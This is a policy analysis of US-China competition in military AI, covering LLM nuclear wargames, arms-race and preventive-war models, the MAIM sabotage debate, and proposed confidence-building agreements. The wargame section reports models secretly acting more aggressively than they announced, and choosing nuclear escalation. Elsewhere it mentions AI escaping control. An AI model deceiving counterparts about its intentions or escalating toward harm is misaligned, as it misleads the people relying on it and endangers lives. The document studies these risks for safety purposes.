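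*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

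Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that tactical, or non-strategic, nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
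| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a smaller nuclear move into a full attack. Gemini reached it once, by choosing it.

The models often misled each other. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than its signals. An opponent that relied on its early announcements would have been badly prepared for its later actions.

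No model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or an attack, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that seemed safe in a slow crisis could behave very differently in a war between autonomous forces, which would be fast.

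*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found much less escalation. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and could make any move. The countries avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that country the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

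League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the freedom to choose any move made the difference. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation for why models escalate. Models learn from what people have written, and strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a nuclear crisis.

The older experiment by Lamparth and colleagues gives some support to the idea that goals matter. They ran the game with and without the president's list of priorities, which put protecting American troops first but also included avoiding escalation. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese boats more often, and the other two models were less likely to hold fire. Both explanations could be right. Training may incline a model to escalate, and an order to win or to protect troops may lead it to act on that inclination.

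A model's advice may also depend on how likely its side is to win. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) collected 64,000 answers from a small OpenAI model about whether to order an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a scenario that closely resembled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the average score was about 20 points higher when the chance of a quick victory was at least 70 percent than when it was 30 percent or less. High public support at home added about 23 points. An AI adviser might therefore recommend war more often to a country that AI has made militarily dominant.

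The number of answers makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Chupilkin used 640 descriptions and repeated each one 100 times. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight. The results also depended heavily on the model. Average scores ranged from about 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose answers favored invasion less when victory was likely.

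### Why this is weak evidence about weapons

Payne's results are poor evidence about whether drones near Taiwan would open fire by mistake, because most autonomous weapons do not work like a language model playing a president. The language model has to choose between actions such as a concession and a nuclear strike. The software in an attack drone recognizes targets, steers toward them and follows limits that its operators have set.

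These games are more relevant to AI systems that advise leaders or command other machines, such as the DeepSeek-based system that the PLA has requested. But an armed force would probably retrain such a model and restrict what it could do. Keating reports that some researchers have obtained less escalatory advice by changing the instructions they give models. AI companies have also released newer models since Payne's games, and those might play differently.

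Models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Two large autonomous forces have never fought a war, so a model advising on one might rely on examples from the Cold War, when leaders usually had longer to think.

### What games can measure

Games with human players are good at revealing ways a crisis could go wrong that their designers did not expect. In the RAND game, for example, players used autonomy settings as signals. Designers can then look for the same behavior in other games, and governments can prepare for it.

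Wargames cannot show how likely a war is, because their designers decide that a crisis will happen and often what the opponent will do. Every team in the game by Lamparth and colleagues faced a misfire, so the misfires are not evidence of how often real weapons misfire. League and Dawson add that players have a strong bias toward action, whereas real leaders can wait. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot correct for these distortions by comparing games with real cases.

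Games can also miss rare dangers. If a problem would start a war in one crisis out of 20, ten games would have a 60 percent chance of never showing it. A set of games without a war is therefore weak evidence that autonomous forces are safe.

### What would a test of all three conditions need?

The table shows which conditions the main studies tested. A dash means that a study reported no result on that condition.

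| Study | A lead in military AI | Partial knowledge of the rival's AI | No human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | — | — | Some systems |
| Lamparth and colleagues | — | — | An option for the teams |
| Keating's account of the Hoover game | — | — | An option that every group rejected |
| CSIS | — | Yes | — |
| Keay and Peters | A lead in nuclear weapons instead | — | — |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | — | — | Nuclear launch only |
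| Payne | A lead in technology generally | Hidden accidents instead | Models made every decision |
| League and Dawson | A small nuclear advantage instead | — | Models made every decision |

Payne's simulation comes closest to combining the three conditions, but it only approximates each one. One country had better technology overall but no particular advantage in AI weapons. The models could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks, which is different from not knowing how good the other side's AI is. And the models replaced national leaders, who in the simplest version of this future would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

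A full experiment with human players would need eight versions of the same crisis, because each of the three conditions could be present or absent. With 48 teams, each version would get only six. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one condition raised the share of teams striking first from 30 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 186 teams, or roughly 830 experts if the teams were as large as those of Lamparth and colleagues. Testing whether the three conditions make each other worse would take even more teams.

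A simpler experiment could give China a lead and both sides partial knowledge in every game, and vary only whether people could intervene at the start of the fighting. Each team would set rules for its autonomous forces before the crisis. In half of the games, the two sides' software would then fight for the first few minutes before the players could intervene. With 48 teams, the researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of crises that became wars. But the effect might be that large if a flash war is as serious a danger as Scharre fears.

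## Would the side falling behind race, sabotage or attack?

If China were overtaking the United States in military AI, Washington would most likely build and field weapons faster. It might also try to slow China down through hacking and covert sabotage. It would be least likely to start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from growing stronger, mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons. The danger of war would be greatest if China's lead grew quickly and American leaders expected it to last.

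The choice also depends on timing. While China is approaching AI-enabled dominance, the United States can hope to prevent it and may still have the stronger force. Once China is dominant, an American attack would probably fail, so Washington would have to live with the Chinese lead or catch up.

### When an arms race settles down

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Each country adds arms in response to its rival's arms and cuts back because arms are expensive. Each also has a fixed grievance that would make it arm even against a weak rival. If x stands for American arms and y for Chinese arms, the yearly changes are

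change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = kx − ay + g

where k is how strongly each side reacts, a is how strongly cost restrains it, and g is the grievance. Say that k is 0.5, a is 0.8 and g is 30. The race then settles when each side has 100 units of arms. At that level each country adds 50 in reaction to the other and 30 out of grievance, and cost makes it give up 80.

If each government thinks its rival has m times as many arms as it really has, k is in effect 0.5m, because each reacts to the arsenal it imagines. The race then settles only if 0.5m is less than 0.8, so m must be below 1.6. Overestimating by 20 percent raises the level at which the race settles from 100 to 150, and overestimating by 50 percent raises it to 600. If both sides start at 100 and each thinks the other has twice as much, the race never settles. They reach 150 after one year, 210 after two and 282 after three.

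If only one government overestimates the other's arms, it has to do so by a larger factor, about 2.6, before the arms race grows without limit. A smaller error still leaves both countries with more arms than if both had counted correctly. If Washington thinks China has twice the arms it really has, and Beijing counts correctly, the United States ends up with 386 units and China with 279.

During the missile gap, the CIA's forecast of Soviet ICBMs was at one point 18 times too high. Errors this large are plausible for military AI, and both sides could overestimate each other at once.

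Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. A government that does think can decide that some weapons are not worth matching, or answer a fleet of drones with cheap decoys. The model is most useful for showing how much a shared mistake can cost two countries that would otherwise have stopped building up their weapons.

### Is this really an arms race?

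Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military AI competition is not an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because they are competing. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it is above 10 percent and can reach 25 percent.

By that standard, spending on AI was small. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defense budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1 percent and that, judging by its spending, the Pentagon's real priority was a fighter jet. He describes the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI. He argues that it hardly matters whether American laboratories are a few months ahead of Chinese ones if the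 American military is five to ten years behind the best commercial AI.

Neither figure describes spending in 2026, and AI spending can grow rapidly while it is still a small share of the budget. Suppose AI took 1 percent of a defense budget and doubled every year while all other spending stayed flat. The whole budget would first grow by more than 10 percent in the fifth year, when AI would take about a quarter of it. Wallace's test could therefore miss the early years of an AI arms race.

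AI could also set off a race in other weapons. If China reaches 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, its arsenal will grow by about 13 percent a year. That pace is closer to a traditional arms race than anything in the AI budget, though the growth may have causes other than AI, and Wallace measured spending rather than warheads.

Scharre prefers to call the problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another less safe. His example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French research, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either army gaining much. He thinks AI could also leave both sides worse off by speeding up combat. Each side could automate more to keep pace until neither had much control, even without any increase in spending.

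### Skipping tests to catch up

A country in a hurry may field weapons before it knows whether they work. While the United States was developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, four crashes killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

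Suppose each test has a 2 percent chance of exposing a certain flaw. All 103 tests would have about an 88 percent chance of finding it, but 33 tests would have only a 49 percent chance. An autonomous weapon would probably need many more tests than an aircraft, because it has to cope with an enemy who is trying to confuse it.

A slow bureaucracy does not stop a military from rushing. Scharre points out that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment, yet the Pentagon started producing it before its first test flight.

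Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he worries about the PLA taking such risks, either because it feels behind or because Xi Jinping orders it to deploy a weapon. If China led, the United States would feel behind instead. Its leaders are already impatient. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Hegseth took this view while the United States was ahead, so a Chinese lead would probably strengthen it.

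### Why a declining country might attack

In Fearon's bargaining model, two governments can go to war because they disagree about who would win. The American political scientist Robert Powell showed how they can fight even when they agree, if the balance of power is about to shift quickly. He called this a commitment problem because the rising country cannot commit to not using its future strength, and the declining country knows it.

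Suppose the United States and China are competing over influence in East Asia, worth 100 in this decade and 100 in the next. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything in both decades. America's chance of winning is 0.9 now, but Chinese AI will reduce it to 0.1 by the next decade. If the United States fights now, it can expect

0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170.

If the United States keeps the peace, China can concede at most the full 100 this decade. In the next decade China could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would leave the United States no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to Washington, and war looks better.

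To prevent that war, China could promise the United States 70 in the next decade, which would make peace as good as war for Washington. China would keep 30, more than the 10 it could expect from fighting now. But once China was strong, it would have no reason to hand over more than 20, so Washington would not believe the promise.

The result changes with the size of the shift and the cost of war:

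| America's chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war to each side | War now is worth | The best peace is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 10 | 170 | 120 |
| 0.9, then 0.7 | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 10 | 110 | 140 |
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 200 |

A small decline does not make war worthwhile, even for a country that would almost certainly win. In the last case, war is so damaging that China would not fight in the next decade even with a 0.9 chance of winning, so the United States could in principle keep everything. Even if the United States got nothing in the next decade, the 100 it gets in this decade would still be worth more than war.

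In the most dangerous case, war stops being attractive once it costs each side 35. If a nuclear war would cost 1,000, as in the earlier examples, a 2.5 percent chance of escalation would add 25 to the original cost of 10, just reaching that threshold. The risk of escalation is the strongest reason to expect Washington not to attack.

The model also assumes that victory is permanent, which is doubtful. If an American victory settled only the first decade and China recovered in time for the next, war would be worth 80 now and 20 later, or 100 in all, and peace would be better. Sinking a Chinese fleet would not remove the factories and engineers that made China strong. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

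A mistaken forecast could still start a war. Suppose America's chance of winning will really fall from 0.9 to 0.7, but intelligence analysts predict a fall to 0.1. Washington would then see a reason to attack that better information would have removed. This danger is especially serious with AI, because American leaders would be acting on a guess about software that China had not yet finished.

History offers some evidence both ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided not to, even though China did not yet have a bomb to retaliate with. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

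Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as AI research. They think leaders may also dismiss extremely powerful AI as science fiction until it exists. They expect the danger to be much greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, because the other side might then expect permanent defeat. A Chinese lead based on faster adoption and more drones would grow more gradually, giving Washington less reason to attack.

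### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that does not want a war might try to damage its rival's AI instead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between the United States and China. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the AI. They would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Expecting this, no country would try to race ahead.

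Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

- Spying on AI companies' messages, devices and buildings
- Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often
- Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
- Missile strikes or other physical attacks on the same targets
- Wider attacks, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

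They think this form of deterrence already exists, because large data centers are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, they want each side to make clear how it would respond and to build data centers far from cities. They also advise against fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

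One example of a physical attack came in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to banks, businesses and consumers in the region. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the drones caused fires and power outages, and firefighting did further damage.

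The attacks confirm that cheap drones can damage data centers. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because Iran was already at war with the United States and the buildings were in neither country. Nobody knows how the United States or China would respond if a data center on its own soil were bombed by the other.

### Why the threat might not work

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure when the other had reached the critical point, so each would watch for it constantly and might attack by mistake. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since restated their objections in *Promoting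 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to do so. This seems the most serious objection. In the earlier model of first strikes, MAIM requires both countries to keep their thresholds for attack low.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can usually see who launched it, whereas AI improves in small steps and a cyberattack may be hard to trace. A country facing sabotage might also deter it by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

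AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM needs each country to observe the other's progress, and that this is more difficult than its supporters admit. Suppose that 10 of China's 100 largest data centers host dangerous projects, and that American intelligence flags 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 26 data centers, 18 of them harmless. If the United States attacked them all, more than two-thirds of its targets would be mistakes.

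Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each one is, on the assumption that the United States leads:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

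Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments. Raising each by ten points would change the result to 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would change it to 15 percent.

### If China were the leader

Delaney notes that the same reasoning could apply if the two countries' roles were reversed. The United States would then be considering sabotage, and each of the three steps would look different.

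American leaders would have less reason to expect total defeat if China's lead were only in conventional war. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which does not. AI-enabled dominance is subnuclear, because American submarines could still retaliate. If that cut the chance of the first step in Delaney's estimate from 70 to 40 percent, and the chances of the other two steps stayed the same, the total would fall to about 14 percent.

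American leaders might still react as if everything were at stake. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause in American AI development could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The United States would be good at sabotage. Most experts believe that it and Israel built Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The United States can also restrict sales of chips and the machines that make them, which is a slower and less violent way to hold China back.

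Sabotage would do little about the most plausible kind of Chinese lead. Wrecking a data center might delay a new model, but it would not stop thousands of finished drones with onboard processors, or undo the training of PLA units that had learned to use AI well. To stop those drones and units, the United States would have to attack factories and bases, which would mean war.

China would also be less likely to back down than Delaney expects the United States to be. If China expected to win most conventional battles, it could retaliate near Taiwan, where American forces are weakest. It might also mistake sabotage of its military networks for preparation for a nuclear first strike. Spying and small acts of sabotage are therefore much more likely than open attacks on Chinese data centers.

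### The case against racing

Racing seems sensible if losing would be a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but when both race they end up worse off than if neither had.

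Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out the dangers of racing, which include preventive war and losing control of AI. Suppose each country that races adds a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If its rival races, it still does slightly better by racing too, getting −1 instead of −1.5. Each country's best choice is now to do what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to race.

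Each side's beliefs therefore matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They also note that Washington has loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be an odd choice if it were racing China.

The best argument for racing is that a comfortable lead leaves time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays influenced the debate in Washington, made this argument for the United States. Rendall and colleagues reply that it assumes China would not attack first and the United States would use its lead to work on safety. The argument is even less useful to a country that has already fallen behind, because it has no such lead.

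Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can win an AI race, because they think it has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from its success what was possible, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. By the same logic, the United States could close much of a Chinese lead in software by copying China's advances.

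Leads in manufacturing last longer. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where factories and practical experience have kept a few countries ahead for decades. China's advantage in making drones is of this kind, so the United States would have a reason to build up its drone industry early, whether or not it raced to build better models.

### After China is dominant

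Once China expected to win most conventional battles, the United States would have little reason to start a war. In the first example from Powell's model, an American attack in the second decade would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, while peace would be worth up to 20. American leaders would no longer have a motive for preventive war, though they could still fight to defend an ally or because they had misjudged the military balance.

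The United States could not rely on promises China made before becoming dominant. Delaney argues that a dominant country escapes the usual international pressure, so it is hard to think of any promise that would still bind it. One idea is to train a country's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but a government may not want to accept that limit, and its rivals would have to check the software. A dominant China might still choose restraint, because using force would be expensive and could disrupt its trade.

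Catching up might take a long time. Scharre expects the largest gains from AI to come from the wider economy, and compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent. Countries that adopted new technology late could stay weak for generations, even though the basic inventions were not secret.

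A RAND paper on resilience suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes. If China gained its lead by deploying systems quickly, it might have more failures to deal with. The United States could learn from those failures, provided it had not rushed out unreliable systems of its own.

An American recovery could bring back the danger of preventive war, this time with China as the country that feared decline. Suppose China's chance of winning a war is 0.9, but American progress will reduce it to 0.5 over the next decade. War now would be worth 170 to China, and the best peace 160. A 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war would cancel the difference. China might instead try to slow the recovery by sabotaging American AI, and its lead would make that easier.

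## What agreements could reduce the danger?

The United States and China could reduce the danger most easily by agreeing on how their autonomous forces should behave when they meet and how to tell each other about accidents. Each side could check whether the other follows the rules for encounters by watching its ships and drones. Limits on the weapons' software would matter more in a war, but they would be very hard to verify. As of early December 2026, the two governments have promised to talk about AI and keep humans in charge of it, but they have published no joint rules for how their armed forces use it.

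### What Washington and Beijing have promised

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define "control" or create a way to verify it. They called only for prudence in other military uses of AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists were more cautious about the new channels for talks.

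The September summit in Washington produced more specific promises. The two governments used different names for the same plans because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced an "SI Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur by November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also promised a communication channel for AI incidents. Beijing added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

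Officials had already held one exchange on AI, during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). There is no public sign that they held the one promised for November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming, as did a Caixin opinion article a week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* [China-US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next] (2026). The governments may be counting the conversation about AI that Trump and Xi had in Shenzhen on November 19 as the promised exchange. If officials did meet separately, they have not announced any results.

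The two governments described the Shenzhen conversation differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side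 had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi met President Putin in Shenzhen on the same day. Their talks produced only general language on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

This future could come about even if both governments kept the promise as Bessent described it. A president could decide to go to war, which would satisfy the requirement for a human decision, and then launch thousands of drones that nobody could stop.

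### What each measure could do

Most of the proposals are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misreading a rival. They mainly address partial knowledge and a lack of human control, and none would remove a Chinese lead.

| Measure | Condition it addresses | How easily could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting accidents | Partial knowledge | Only when an accident happens |
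| Rules for encounters | No human in the loop | Fairly easily, by watching |
| Marking autonomous forces | Partial knowledge | Partly, since markings can be false |
| Keeping forces apart | No human in the loop | Fairly easily, with radar and satellites |
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | No human in the loop | Hardly at all |
| A shared definition of human control | Both of these | A definition needs no checking, but compliance does |

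### Reporting accidents

If American drones attacked a Chinese ship without orders, Washington would use the communication channel to tell Beijing that the attack was a mistake, which drones were involved and what it was doing to stop them.

Beijing would have to consider that Washington might be lying when it calls an attack an accident. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 50 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects Washington to send such a message after 90 percent of accidents, but also after 40 percent of deliberate attacks, as a trick. Receiving the message would lower Beijing's estimate only to 31 percent. If no message arrived, the estimate would rise to 86 percent, so a channel that people expect to work can make silence more alarming.

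The message would be more convincing if Washington also pulled its other drones out of the area. If Beijing expected such a withdrawal after 80 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, its estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate would fall to 6 percent. The channel would therefore be most useful if the two sides agreed in advance on what the country responsible for an accident should do, as well as whom it should call.

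The two sides have not publicly settled those details. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media account's post on the agenda for the November AI talks, argues that the two sides need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens if one side fails to do so.

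The plans also seem to be mainly about commercial AI. The post's examples are models that escape control. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told an American audience he expected to discuss how to test advanced models before their release. A drone that opens fire by mistake might fall under the military memorandum, or under neither arrangement.

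Even a good communication channel would be too slow to stop a battle like the one between the two patrols of uncrewed boats, which lasted only minutes. It could still keep the governments from treating such a battle as the start of a war.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They agreed to keep clear of each other, to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to warn of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

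By a common estimate, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Better relations in the 1970s probably account for part of the drop. The agreement also did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. China makes broad claims over the Taiwan Strait and could likewise decide that a similar agreement does not apply there.

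A version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous forces would need more precise rules. The original set no minimum distance and left captains to judge what was safe, but software needs a specific limit. The two sides might agree that drones must not fly straight at a ship or come within 10 kilometers of it, and that a standard radio signal means "turn away". If such rules cut close approaches by 90 percent, false alarms like those in the earlier example would occur about every 500 days instead of every 50, the same improvement as adding a reliable human check.

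Precise rules are also easier to exploit. China could park drones across a shipping lane, knowing that American boats had to stay 10 kilometers away, and the United States could do the same near a Chinese port. The two countries could use the annual meetings to close these loopholes as well as to compare recordings of incidents.

The two countries could build on existing rules. In 2014 they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and they joined a wider Pacific code that covers radio calls and signals. But those rules were meant mainly for crews, who can talk to each other and decide when to make an exception.

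### Marking and separating the weapons

The two sides could mark uncrewed vessels with a radio signal or a pattern of lights. A second signal could show whether a person was able to stop the vessel. An opponent would then know whether an aggressive turn might be a software error, and whether calling the operator might help.

Marking could also invite harassment, since a captain who knows that a vessel has no crew can ram or seize it without killing anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. In wartime, the signals would help an enemy choose targets, so both sides would probably turn them off.

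Keeping the forces apart would give people time to think. If the drones in the earlier encounter had started 200 kilometers away, they would have needed 33 minutes to arrive instead of three. Separation would be most useful around missile submarine bases and important command posts, where a stray attack could look like the start of a nuclear war. It would be least practical in the narrow Taiwan Strait.

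An American promise would not bind Taiwan, which might have tens of thousands of autonomous drones. Beijing does not treat Taiwan as a state and would be unlikely to sign an agreement with it. Washington could make arms sales conditional on Taiwan following the same rules, but Taiwan's drone defense works by attacking any ship that comes close. Rules for encounters would therefore have to focus on peacetime patrols farther from the island.

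### Nuclear launch and the meaning of control

The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons would be more useful if it also covered how leaders get their information. A president with two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would technically be in control, but would have little time to question it. The two countries could promise that no leader would have to rely on the same AI system both to detect an attack and to recommend a response, and that people would check any warning against a separate source.

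Both sides would have a strong reason to keep a promise not to use automatic launch systems, even without inspections, because a false alarm could lead to the destruction of the country whose system produced it. A government that doubted its missiles would survive an attack might still be tempted to break the promise, and the British experiments suggest that an automatic launch system could also make its threats more believable.

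An unofficial group could help with the definitions. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and national security. Their work includes a shared glossary of AI terms, so that officials can at least tell when they mean different things by the same word. Brookings also hosted a discussion in October 2026 about how to run the official dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

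A good definition of human control would include numerical limits. For example, the two governments could agree that a person must be able to stop a weapon within 30 seconds and before it has attacked more than one target. Both countries' present rules are vague enough to allow weapons that act faster than their operators can respond. Vague wording makes an agreement easier to sign, but then neither side can say when the other has broken it.

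### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspections can verify limits on warhead size more reliably than limits on software, which can be changed after the inspectors leave. If China had 1,000 drones and 100 of them carried warheads larger than an agreement allowed, American inspectors who examined 50 drones at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But if the agreement required human approval for every attack, China could install approved software on all 1,000 drones before the inspection and replace it the next morning, and the inspectors would find no violation even if they examined every drone.

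Inspecting a drone's code would also help an enemy defeat the drone. As a partial solution, China could give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the program that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. Inspectors could later check that a drone was running the same program without reading it. But they could not learn from the hash what the program did, and they would need access to the drone for each check.

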